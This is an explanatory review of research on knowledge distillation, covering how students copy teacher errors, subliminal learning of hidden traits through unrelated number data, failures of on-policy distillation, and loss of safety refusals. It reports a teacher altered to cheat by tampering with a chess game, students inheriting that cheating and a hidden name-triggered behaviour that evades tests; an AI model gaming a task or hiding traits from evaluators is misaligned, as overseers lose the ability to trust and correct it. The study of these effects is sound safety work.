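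They compared these students with two kinds of control model. The first also had the teacher's design and starting weights, but it learned only from the correct labels and saw the training examples in a different order. Its agreement with the teacher shows how much of the agreement comes from a shared design, starting point and data set. The second used the distillation loss, but with the teacher's probabilities replaced by 1/K for each of K options. This keeps the general effect of training on softer targets but removes all information about the teacher.

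The researchers counted knowledge as transferred only if the student was significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of their similarity measures. They then calculated two differences:

gain where the teacher is right = A_right(student) − A_right(control)

gain where the teacher is wrong = A_wrong(student) − A_wrong(control)

A_right is the share of the teacher's correct answers on which the other model makes the same top choice, and A_wrong is the same share for the teacher's incorrect answers. If A_wrong rises more than A_right, the researchers call the result negative asymmetric transfer.

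Each row of the table gives overall agreement with a single teacher. The distilled students have α = 0.9, and the uniform controls have α = 0.1, the value at which they usually did best. In the last row, the teacher is a model the researchers did not train, and the student is smaller than its teacher.

| | Control trained on labels | Control with uniform probabilities | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
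| **SVHN (house numbers)** | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| **TinyImageNet (photographs)** | 84.7% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| **TinyImageNet, teacher trained on distorted images** | 80.4% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| **UrbanSound8K (city sounds)** | 80.8% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| **SpeechCommands (spoken words)** | 85.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| **TinyShakespeare (next character of text)** | 75.4% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| **ImageNet (photographs)** | 73.6% | 74.1% | 76.5% |

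In the first two rows, distillation added almost no agreement beyond the better control. Where it added more, agreement rose more when the teacher was wrong than when it was right. On TinyShakespeare, the gain was up to ten percentage points where the teacher was wrong and just over two where it was right. For the TinyImageNet teacher trained on distorted images, the gain on the teacher's errors was about 12 points. A smaller student on TinyShakespeare gained up to 6.3 points where the teacher was wrong and 1.9 where it was right.

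The students with the uniform "teacher" were often the most accurate. On UrbanSound8K, the best of them reached 80.8%, compared with 79.6% for the best distilled students. Distillation gave the best accuracy on TinyShakespeare and ImageNet, but on several data sets a developer could have gotten the whole improvement from the uniform teacher, whose outputs contain no information about the task.

### Why a student picks up errors

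The training loss explains how an error gets across. For any one training example, the loss is lowest when the student gives option k the probability

S(k) = (1 − α) × y(k) + α × T(k)

where T(k) is the teacher's probability and y(k) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two options and the teacher gives 0.7 to the wrong one. With α at 0.9, the student's ideal probability for the wrong option is 0.63, so it copies the mistake. With α at 0.5 it is 0.35, so the correct label wins.

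A teacher that fits its training data almost perfectly outputs little more than the labels, so a student can't learn much about the teacher from those outputs. The first TinyImageNet teacher was right on 99.98% of its training images. The researchers then trained another teacher on randomly distorted images, which lowered its training accuracy to 84% but raised its test accuracy from 60.5% to 63.9%. The second teacher passed on far more of its mistakes, despite its higher test accuracy.

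As students got larger, their gains on the teacher's errors also grew faster than their gains on its correct answers. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened a TinyShakespeare student from 10% of the teacher's width to all of it, the gain grew about 2.4 times where the teacher was right and more than five times where it was wrong. Raising the temperature from one to four was not much of a remedy, because it cut the smaller student's largest gain on errors from 6.3 points to 2.2 but also cut its gain on correct answers from 1.9 points to 0.1.

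### Is there simply more room to agree on errors?

The asymmetry may simply arise because the controls already agree with the teacher on most of its correct answers, which leaves little room for agreement there to rise. This must explain much of the asymmetry on SVHN. The teacher is right on 95.2% of test images, and the label-trained control is equally accurate but disagrees with it on 4.5%. Because their accuracy is equal, the number of images that only the teacher gets right equals the number that only the control gets right, so at most half of the disagreements can be on images the teacher gets right. Agreement therefore has room to rise by at most 2.4 percentage points on those images, compared with at least 47 on the teacher's errors.

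The same calculation for TinyShakespeare, where the teacher is right 57.3% of the time, gives at most 21 points of room on its correct answers and at least 29 on its errors. The actual room could be much more uneven than that. A fairer measure would divide each gain by the room available:

share of the gap closed = [A(student) − A(control)] / [1 − A(control)]

This measure has the same form as kappa, with the control's agreement in place of chance agreement. Suppose the control matched the teacher on 90% of its correct answers and 56% of its errors. Distillation would then have closed a little over a fifth of the gap to full agreement in both groups, and the greater room for agreement to rise on errors would explain the entire asymmetry. If the control matched 80% and 69% instead, distillation would have closed about a tenth of the gap on correct answers and a third on errors. Both cases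 fit the control's overall agreement of about 75%, so we can't distinguish between the two cases using the overall figures.

The controls had the same design, starting weights, data and softer targets, so the extra shared errors come from this teacher. Whether students *prefer* errors is less certain than the researchers suggest, but that may not matter to the developer. On TinyShakespeare, agreement rose by six points over the better control, while accuracy rose by about half a point. Roughly three-quarters of the additional agreement consists of matching mistakes.

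### A planted error

A further experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues avoids the problem of unequal room by tracking one known mistake. They trained a teacher, a small language model, on Shakespeare's text with every "the" changed to "tha". They then gave its students ordinary prompts containing "th" and counted how often each student continued with "a" or "e".

| | Completions with "tha" | Completions with "the" |
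|---|---|---|
| **Teacher with the planted error** | 454 | 285 |
| **Control trained on labels** | 106 | 665 |
| **Distilled student, α = 0.1** | 106 | 676 |
| **Distilled student, α = 0.5** | 199 | 583 |
| **Distilled student, α = 0.9** | 436 | 344 |

The error didn't transfer at the lowest weight, but at the highest the student made it almost as often as the teacher. The 106 completions in the control are presumably the beginnings of words such as "that", so the effect is the increase above 106. This is the study's most convincing evidence that distillation copies a specific fault, and the effect depends on α as expected from the loss. It is also an easy case, because "the" is so common in English that the student had many chances to learn the wrong spelling.

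### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer could find the planted error by reading a page of the student's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of copying that is much harder to notice, called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that has nothing to do with the trait. The standard experiment has six steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) telling it to love an animal, such as owls.
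2. The teacher continues thousands of short sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a student on what remains, typically about 10,000 examples. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
5. They train a control student in the same way on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.
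6. They ask both students to name their favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

The student often names the teacher's animal far more than the control does. The original study also transferred misaligned behaviour, and it used code and written reasoning as well as numbers. The effects were strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but they appeared for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

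van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added actors and politicians. In one case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. But the effect was uneven. Qwen students trained for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control, and the French model Ministral hardly changed at all.

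Students can pick up more than a favourite animal from their teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it cheated in a chess environment where the only way to win is to tamper with the game. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students trained on numbers from other teachers. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. The student, again trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts containing women's names used in the teacher's training and on none containing men's names.

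### How far it depends on a shared base model

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation is that if a student starts with the same weights as its teacher did, then under suitable conditions a training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, even when those outputs are unrelated to the preference. There is no reason to expect this when the student starts with unrelated weights.

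*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on small language models whose starting weights and training data could be varied separately. It counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model (Pythia)** | 97% | 35.3 points |
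| **Same starting weights, different data order** | 47% | 6.0 points |
| **Different starting weights and data order** | 19% | 0.8 points |
| **Different model families (Pythia and OLMo)** | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model. Sharing one does make the effect much stronger, at least when the student trains on sampled numbers.

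On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, gave a different result. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the teacher still gave a probability to every token at each position, including animal names, after the researchers removed animal words from the text. A developer who filters only the text would miss these probabilities. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when both models had the same base.

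### The dispute about the cause

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that subliminal learning in open models comes from the training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, lets a model be trained further with less compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. A number called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. With a cat-loving teacher, Qwen students named cats in 39% of answers at rank 8 but about 1% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did not produce the effect. The paper concludes that subliminal learning is fragile and needs a rank that is neither too low nor too high.

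*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this comparison. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. The paper reports each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so the 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

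LoRA is therefore not the cause, and Tang and colleagues also found the effect with full fine-tuning. LoRA seems to be one of several constraints that strengthen the effect. It was also strengthened by penalties that keep the student's weights close to their starting point, which developers might add as a precaution. Feng and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that learning a simple preference is an easy way for a constrained student to fit the teacher's data, while an unconstrained student can memorise the examples.

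Part of the earlier paper's findings still holds. The rank-8 student named cats in 39% of answers with the default system prompt it had seen in training, but in under 3% without it. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt as in training, so their results don't contradict this. A trait that a student clearly shows in one setting may therefore go undetected in another.

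*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a different account, in which the student learns a *steering vector* from the teacher's data. A steering vector is a fixed direction that, when added to a model's internal activity, shifts its behaviour much as a system prompt would. Removing that direction from a model prevented nearly all of the effect, and adding it to an untrained model produced the trait. This account fits simple preferences well but may not explain everything. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model to count letters in phrases, and its student's accuracy on that task rose from 27% to 60% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. With the best single steering vector they could find, accuracy reached only 49%.

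A student may also pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on data from a teacher with one trait changed the probabilities of 30 possible answers. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's own.

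That percentage is less dramatic than it sounds, because a random ranking of 30 answers would put one of the other 29 first 97% of the time. The teacher's own trait still came first far more often than chance would predict. The better evidence is that the gains clustered among related answers in all 30 conditions tested, which covered several models and types of data. Someone checking a student for only one trait could therefore miss a neighbouring one.

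### Why agreement on the training task misses inherited traits

In a subliminal learning experiment, agreement on the training task measures only how closely the student and teacher match on number sequences. The test has no questions about animals, politicians or cheating at chess, so the inherited trait doesn't affect the score. Even 100% agreement, or agreement corrected for chance in any way, wouldn't show whether the student had inherited the trait.

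The teacher's traits are also very hard to detect in the training data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers written by a panda-loving teacher from numbers written by a control. Given one sequence of each kind, it would correctly pick the panda-loving teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person reading the sequences would be very unlikely to tell them apart.

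A student's performance on the task is also a poor guide to how much of the trait it has acquired. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences. Within a few passes, the students could reproduce the training sequences and had stopped improving on new ones, but their preference for cats kept rising. A developer tracking only task performance would have missed that the students were becoming more like their teacher in this respect.

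Testing directly for the trait is better but can still fail. Many of these students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. The student that had learned to answer in French would pass any test whose prompts mentioned only men. If the test includes women's names, the teacher also answers in French, so a student that inherited the whole fault would agree perfectly with the teacher.

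## Token-by-token agreement on answers that fail

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own text, and agreement is both the training signal and a check on the result. Agreement can be almost perfect on an answer that is wrong or never ends, because the teacher's probability for each token depends on what the student has already written.

### How on-policy distillation works

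One round of training has five steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher receives the prompt and the student's answer. At each position it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far.
3. For each token in the answer, the training program computes the feedback, log T(token) − log S(token), where T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities.
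4. An update raises the probability of tokens with positive feedback and lowers the probability of tokens with negative feedback, in proportion to its size.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the feedback is +0.59. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the feedback is −2.30. Averaged over all the tokens the student might have written at that position, the feedback equals minus the reverse KL divergence, KL(S ‖ T). The objective is therefore to minimise

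loss = average over the student's answers of Σ over positions, KL(S ‖ T)

Training on the student's own text avoids the mismatch between training and use described earlier. But the teacher gives only the probability of each next token, given the student's text so far, including any mistakes, and doesn't score the answer as a whole.

Suppose a problem requires computing 17 × 6 + 8, and the student writes "17 × 6 = 112" instead of 102. A good teacher would give the wrong digit a low probability. The student then writes "112 + 8 = 120", which is correct addition, so the teacher may well give those tokens a high probability. If the answer has 200 tokens and the models disagree only on the wrong digit, they agree on 99.5% of the tokens even though the final answer is wrong.

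### Agreement on repeated text

The most extreme cases are answers that repeat themselves. Yu and colleagues used mathematics problems to train a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate one with 8 billion. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. On one test problem, the student repeated a fluent paragraph about the domain of a logarithm 399 times, until it reached the limit of 31,744 tokens. On another, it found the correct answer early, then invented and answered 149 more "subproblems".

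The researchers tested how the teacher responds to such loops by building texts that repeated the students' phrases different numbers of times. They measured both models on the same tokens after the repetitions. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and the teacher became more certain of its predictions. In one answer that repeated "You are a helpful assistant", the two models' top choices matched at 100% of positions, and the median divergence was 0.0004.

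A match on top choices in one answer could be an isolated case, but a further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers cut off looping answers 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. After many copies of a sentence, another copy is a sensible prediction, even if it makes the answer worse. The teacher's feedback inside a loop therefore does little to get the student out of it.

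After training, the student still averaged 6.87% on nine mathematics tests, but its average response had grown from about 13,500 tokens to 22,400. About two-thirds of the trained student's responses had no final answer in the required format.

### Training on matched and mismatched positions

Yu and colleagues then tested whether training on positions where the models already agree is useful. A student trained only on the 60% of positions with feedback closest to zero raised its score from 6.87% to 7.18%, while one trained only on the most mismatched 20% reached 14.58%.

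The small gain from matched positions is partly a result of the method, since feedback near zero barely changes the student. More surprisingly, discarding four-fifths of the positions more than doubled the score of ordinary on-policy distillation. But average length rose further, to 29,700 tokens, so the loops hadn't stopped. Matched positions can still be useful. When the teacher and student were much more alike from the start, training on the matched 60% raised the score from 37.1% to 42.2%, compared with 45.7% for training on all positions.

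The remedy they propose, TIDE, treats two kinds of disagreement differently and ignores positions where the models roughly agree:

- **The student overrates a token.** Ordinary feedback has no lower limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero, and the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the total gradient (the combined push on the student's weights). TIDE replaces the feedback a with 2(exp(a/2) − 1), which is close to a when a is small and never falls below −2.
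- **The student underrates a token.** A student can't get feedback on a token it never writes. Where the teacher's first choice was outside the student's top 16, the student's median probability for it was about 0.0002, so it would need roughly 4,900 attempts on average to write it once. TIDE trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens at such positions.

With both corrections, average length fell to 7,300 tokens and the student's score rose to 20.3%, still well below the teacher's 36.6%. For the more similar pair, TIDE beat ordinary on-policy distillation by only one percentage point.

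### What starts the loops

Yu and colleagues describe the loops as an exploit, in which the student reduces the measured divergence by writing text that the teacher will continue in the same way. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) later suggested a simpler cause. The student and teacher, which are the same models Yu and colleagues used, end their answers with different special tokens. When the student writes its own stop token, the teacher gives it almost no probability, and this extremely negative feedback teaches the student not to stop. The student doesn't learn to use the teacher's stop token either, because it hardly ever writes it.

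The researchers tested this by changing only how training handled the stop tokens. In one control, they treated the two tokens as equivalent. In the other, they removed the training signal wherever the student wrote a stop token. The overlap in the table is the probability that the teacher gives to tokens in both models' top 16.

| | Answers that reached the length limit | Average length in validation (tokens) | Overlap |
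|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 95% | 7,234 | 0.988 |
| **Stop tokens treated as equivalent** | 25% | 3,939 | 0.989 |
| **No training signal from stop tokens** | 25% | 3,761 | about 0.99 |

Both controls prevented the collapse, but the overlap barely changed. A developer monitoring the overlap would have seen nearly the same healthy value whether 25% or 95% of answers reached the limit.

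One mismatched token can do so much damage partly because all positions share the same weights. In a batch that Zhang and colleagues examined from a related pair of models, a single stop token received feedback of −22.5 and accounted for 32% of the measured influence that 200 selected positions had on one another. When many positions contributed to an update, the probability of a given token moved in the direction of its own feedback only about half the time. The type of token matters too. When the researchers imposed a similar penalty on ordinary tokens, such as "So" or a heading mark, the student stopped using them and lost little accuracy, since an answer doesn't need those tokens in the way it needs an ending.

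The stop-token account fits several of Yu and colleagues' results. A student that solves a problem and then invents 149 more may be unable to stop. One part of TIDE trains the student on the teacher's preferred tokens, which would include the teacher's stop token. By itself, this part cut average answer length from 22,400 to 13,900 tokens, whereas selecting mismatched positions made answers longer. The more similar pair was two versions of one model, which presumably share a stop token, and the student's answers got shorter in training. But those models were also more alike in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

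The way training assigns credit is another reason to avoid the word "exploit". Under the full objective, a token would get credit for making later tokens easier to match, but Zhang and colleagues show that the usual update credits each token only for the feedback at its own position. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of update, so their training doesn't directly reward a student for steering towards text that is easy to match. Loops can still persist once they start, because the teacher hardly corrects them.

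A third explanation is that averaging feedback over tokens shrinks the penalty on a long wrong answer, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. If the first 500 tokens of a wrong answer receive total feedback of −100, the average is −0.2 per token. If the student then adds 4,500 tokens of filler with feedback near zero, the average shrinks to −0.02, although the answer is no more correct. In their experiments, average feedback rose while accuracy fell. They also found the opposite failure, in which a student stopped after a safe opening phrase that the teacher rated highly.

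Dilution clearly makes average feedback a poor measure of progress and weakens the correction to the original mistake. It is less clear that it causes long answers. When each token gets credit only for its own feedback, adding filler isn't rewarded for reducing the average. However, Wang and colleagues saw answers grow to the limit when the student and teacher had both been through chat training. Such Qwen models would normally share a stop token, and if these did, mismatched stop tokens can't be the only cause.

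Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on what starts the loops, because the collapse disappeared when they changed one suspected cause. Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence on why the loops continue. Repeating Yu and colleagues' training with matching stop tokens would show how many of their loops have another cause.

### Agreement on ordinary wrong answers

Loops are easy to detect by measuring length or repetition. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) examines ordinary wrong answers, which are harder to detect. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student wrote 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher scored every token. Fewer than 2% of the answers reached the length limit. Ma took these measurements before any distillation, so training had not affected the scores.

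For each token, with r = log S(token) − log T(token), Ma calculated

divergence = exp(−r) − 1 + r

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Ma counted a token as low-divergence if the result was at most 0.15, which means the student's probability was between about 0.6 and 1.8 times the teacher's. Tokens fall into four groups, depending on whether they were low-divergence and whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of all tokens in each group for the main pair of models, for an older pair, and for problems the main teacher had solved in all four attempts. The last two rows follow from the first four.

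| | Qwen3 pair | Qwen2.5 pair | Qwen3 pair, problems the teacher solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low divergence, correct answer** | 24.58% | 26.71% | 79.43% |
| **High divergence, correct answer** | 1.61% | 1.19% | 4.66% |
| **Low divergence, wrong answer** | 67.84% | 67.68% | 14.76% |
| **High divergence, wrong answer** | 5.96% | 4.43% | 1.16% |
| **Low-divergence share of tokens in correct answers** | 93.9% | 95.7% | 94.5% |
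| **Low-divergence share of tokens in wrong answers** | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.7% |

Ma's main result is that 67.84% of tokens had low divergence but belonged to wrong answers. That is almost exactly the share expected if the two properties were unrelated. Overall, 92.4% of tokens had low divergence and 73.8% were in wrong answers, which would give an overlap of 68.2%. The comparison in the last two rows is more informative. Agreement was only about two percentage points lower in wrong answers than in correct ones, so it is a very weak indicator of whether an answer is right.

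The teacher may have been unable to solve many of these problems. It was right in 38% of its own attempts, hardly better than the student's 36%. The last column helps test this explanation because it covers 1,033 problems on which the student was right 87% of the time. Low-divergence tokens in wrong answers fell to 14.76% of the total because there were fewer wrong answers, but 92.7% of the tokens in those answers still had low divergence. A teacher that can solve a problem from the beginning may still give high probabilities to the rest of a failed attempt.

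Wrong answers were longer than correct ones, averaging 1,270 tokens against 793, so counting tokens gives them more weight. They made up 64% of answers but 74% of tokens. If every answer counted equally and wrong answers kept the same share of low-divergence tokens, the 67.84% figure would be about 59%. To check whether a few long answers explained the result, Ma repeated the measurement with several thresholds and looked at each answer separately. Depending on the threshold, between 89% and 100% of wrong answers had low divergence on more than 80% of their tokens.

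Some teachers agree more with a student's wrong answers than with its correct ones. Wang and colleagues compared the average feedback on each and found that a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning gave persistently more favourable feedback on the wrong answers. This was the most capable of the four teachers they compared, yet its student's accuracy stayed near 2% on a hard mathematics test. A smaller teacher, also trained with reinforcement learning, produced the best student.

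### Why these signals do not locate the mistake

Ma argues that a developer can't tell where an answer went wrong by combining each token's divergence with the correctness of the final answer, for example by ignoring agreement on wrong answers. Suppose a training rule weights each token using only these two signals. In a wrong answer, a sound step before the mistake and a consistent step after it can have the same divergence. The rule would then give both steps the same weight, even though the student should imitate the first but perhaps not the second.

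Ma tried three simple ways to use the signals. One student trained on all its answers and another only on its correct ones. The third also trained only on its correct answers, but with an added term that favoured whole correct answers over whole wrong answers to the same problem. In that order, the students' final accuracies were 76.2%, 75.2% and 77.0%, and low-divergence tokens made up 28.3%, 27.5% and 33.4% of their wrong answers. The most accurate student therefore also agreed most with the teacher on wrong answers. With two runs of each method, the differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods.

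The argument is sound for rules that consider one token at a time, but it doesn't exclude rules that use token order, such as one that looks for the first sharp disagreement in a wrong answer. That rule would find the mistake in the example with 112. It would fail where the first disagreement was harmless, perhaps a different choice of notation. Ma found high-divergence tokens in correct answers in every run.

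Ma suggests three kinds of extra information: labels for each step, comparisons that align correct and wrong answers to the same problem, and attempts by the teacher to finish the student's partial answer. The last would show directly where an answer becomes hard to complete correctly. If the teacher usually succeeds when continuing after line four but usually fails after line five, the mistake is probably in line five. All three take more work than scoring the tokens once, and Ma did not test them.

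### A few tokens that change the answer

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much disagreements between student and teacher matter by intervening while the student generated text. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the teacher a 4-billion-parameter one. The two models' top choices differed at 13.9% of 5.2 million positions, and the 20% of positions with the highest divergence accounted for 94% of the training loss.

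The researchers then replaced the student's token with the teacher's top choice at some of these disagreements and let the student continue the answer. They did this for four answers to each of 200 mathematics problems.

| Replacements per answer | Which disagreements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | None | 28.4% |
| **4** | The teacher gave the student's token a probability below 0.001% | 38.4% |
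| **About 23** | Random | 36.1% |
| **About 157** | Random | 57.3% |
| **About 408** | Random, covering about 90% of disagreements | 74.5% |

The teacher alone scored 76.9%. The student nearly matched it when the teacher overruled almost every disagreement, which is not very surprising. The second row is more striking because replacing four tokens, or 0.25% of an average answer of about 1,600 tokens, raised accuracy by ten percentage points. A student and teacher that differed on only those four tokens would agree on 99.75% of the text.

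An average over tokens has the same weakness as raw agreement on rare refusals, because the common, easy cases dominate it. Most tokens finish a word, copy a number or complete a phrase, and any competent model would choose them. Suppose a reply to a dangerous request has 300 tokens and the first five determine whether the model refuses. If two models agree on 98% of the other 295, their overall agreement is 98.0% when they agree on all five and 96.4% when they agree on none. None of these studies measured refusals, so we don't know how often a few tokens decide one, but when they do, disagreement on those tokens will barely change the average.

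Training a student to agree more often also differs from replacing its tokens as it writes. After on-policy distillation, the student agreed with the teacher at 35.5% of the positions where they had originally differed, but new disagreements appeared elsewhere, numbering 12.9% of the original ones. Agreement on the original student's texts therefore rose from about 86% to 89%. Yet across several pairs of models, Li and colleagues found that accuracy did not consistently improve as agreement grew, and sometimes it fell. They suspect that training destabilises choices elsewhere. In some runs the student kept the same top choice as the teacher but gave it less probability and so wrote it less often, which a count of matching top choices would miss.

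Researchers disagree about which mismatches a student should train on. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds that students move towards the teacher more readily where the teacher's preferred tokens are already among the student's likely choices. Training on only the 5% of positions with both large disagreement and this overlap often matched or beat training on all positions. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, emphasize tokens that the student would almost never write.

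Li and colleagues' results help to reconcile the two approaches. Where the teacher's choice was outside the student's top 16, replacing a single token raised the success rate by 5.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for all disagreements. But training with the usual loss resolved only 14.6% of those disagreements, against 37.0% of the others. It therefore makes sense to skip such positions when using that loss, and to include them when training directly on the teacher's preferred tokens, as TIDE does.

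### Agreement inside the network

All the measures so far compare the models' final outputs. *On-Policy Transition Distillation* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares how the two models arrive at them. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and applying its output step to an intermediate layer gives a rough prediction of the next token. The paper measures how this prediction changes between pairs of layers in each model, then compares the student's changes with the teacher's.

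The experiment used 480 answers to 60 mathematics questions. The questions were chosen because the student had answered each one correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The answers to each question were ranked by how closely the student's internal changes followed the teacher's. In the quarter with the least agreement, 38.4% of answers were correct, compared with 54.1% in the quarter with the most. When the same answers were ranked by agreement at the final layer, greater agreement went with lower accuracy.

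The design compares answers to the same question, so easy questions can't produce the trend by themselves. But the middle two quarters had similar accuracy, and the results show only an association in one student on a small set of questions.

You et al. then added internal agreement to the training objective, a better test of its usefulness. For a student with 1.5 billion parameters, the overall score across mathematics, coding and instruction following rose from 37.9% to 39.6%. For a 4-billion-parameter student trained on mathematics and coding, it rose from 33.8% to 34.7%, but a simpler method did equally well by matching the predictions at intermediate layers without considering how they changed.

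## Safety behaviour that ordinary test prompts do not measure

Comparing tokens or layers is more detailed than comparing labels, but all these measures depend on the test prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a dangerous request that the teacher refuses, and a student answers every such request but matches the teacher on everything else. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous requests, in which case measured agreement is 100%.

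Training has the same gap, because the loss compares the two models only on the training prompts. Many different settings of the student's weights would give the same outputs on those prompts. The student uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on recipes can change how it responds to a request for a weapon, and the loss does not measure that change. Refusals are especially vulnerable because ordinary prompts rarely call for them. A student that started as a chat model may lose its refusals, and one that started without any may never learn them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) therefore recommends that developers run adversarial safety tests on distilled students even when the training data looks harmless.

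Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, treat the two kinds of behaviour as separate quantities. R is the probability that a model answers an ordinary prompt, and S is the probability that it responds safely to a hazardous one. With logit(u) = ln[u / (1 − u)], they define

K = logit(R) + logit(S)

K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart. The main claim is that K stays fixed when a developer only makes a given model more or less willing to refuse. In data from an earlier experiment that varied one model's refusal threshold, K stayed close to 3.47. At that value, a model that answers 90% of ordinary prompts responds safely to 78% of hazardous ones, and a model that answers 99% responds safely to only 25%. A test made up of ordinary prompts measures only R, which is an even weaker guide to S in a student because distillation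 can also change K. Du and colleagues support their account of distillation with theory, not with a distillation experiment, but it is still useful to distinguish changes in K from changes in willingness to refuse.

### Distilling on harmless data

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested how harmless training data affects a student that already refuses harmful requests. They used three pairs of chat models, each with a teacher of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a student of 2 to 3 billion from the same family. The students trained on a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions, with equal weight on the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities.

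The researchers varied the prompt template that wraps each instruction. They used either plain text or a chat template, which adds special markers where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. They then tested every student on the same safety tests, in the chat format that users would normally encounter. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer on two of the four tests.

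| | HarmBench: original student | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template | SORRY-Bench: original student | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| **Gemma** | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| **Qwen** | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

The chat template did more damage than plain text in every row. It also produced the larger gain on ordinary instructions, measured by how much a student's wording overlapped with reference answers. For Llama, this score rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with the chat template and to 24.8 with plain text.

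Much of the loss of safety also occurred without a teacher. Budathoki and colleagues also trained students on the reference answers alone. With the chat template, the Gemma student trained this way gave unsafe answers to 53.2% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than the distilled student. Qwen's results were also about the same with and without a teacher, but Llama's unsafe answers on HarmBench rose to 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one. So in two of the three families, the loss looks like a general effect of further training on harmless data.

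The researchers attribute the loss mainly to the student's template, but their comparison suggests that using the template for both student and teacher matters more. When they gave the chat template to only the student or only the teacher, for Llama and Gemma, the rate of unsafe answers stayed within 2.3 percentage points of the original student's. A student may learn less from a teacher that sees the prompt in a different format, which would also leave its refusals intact. It would help to know how well these mismatched students did on ordinary instructions.

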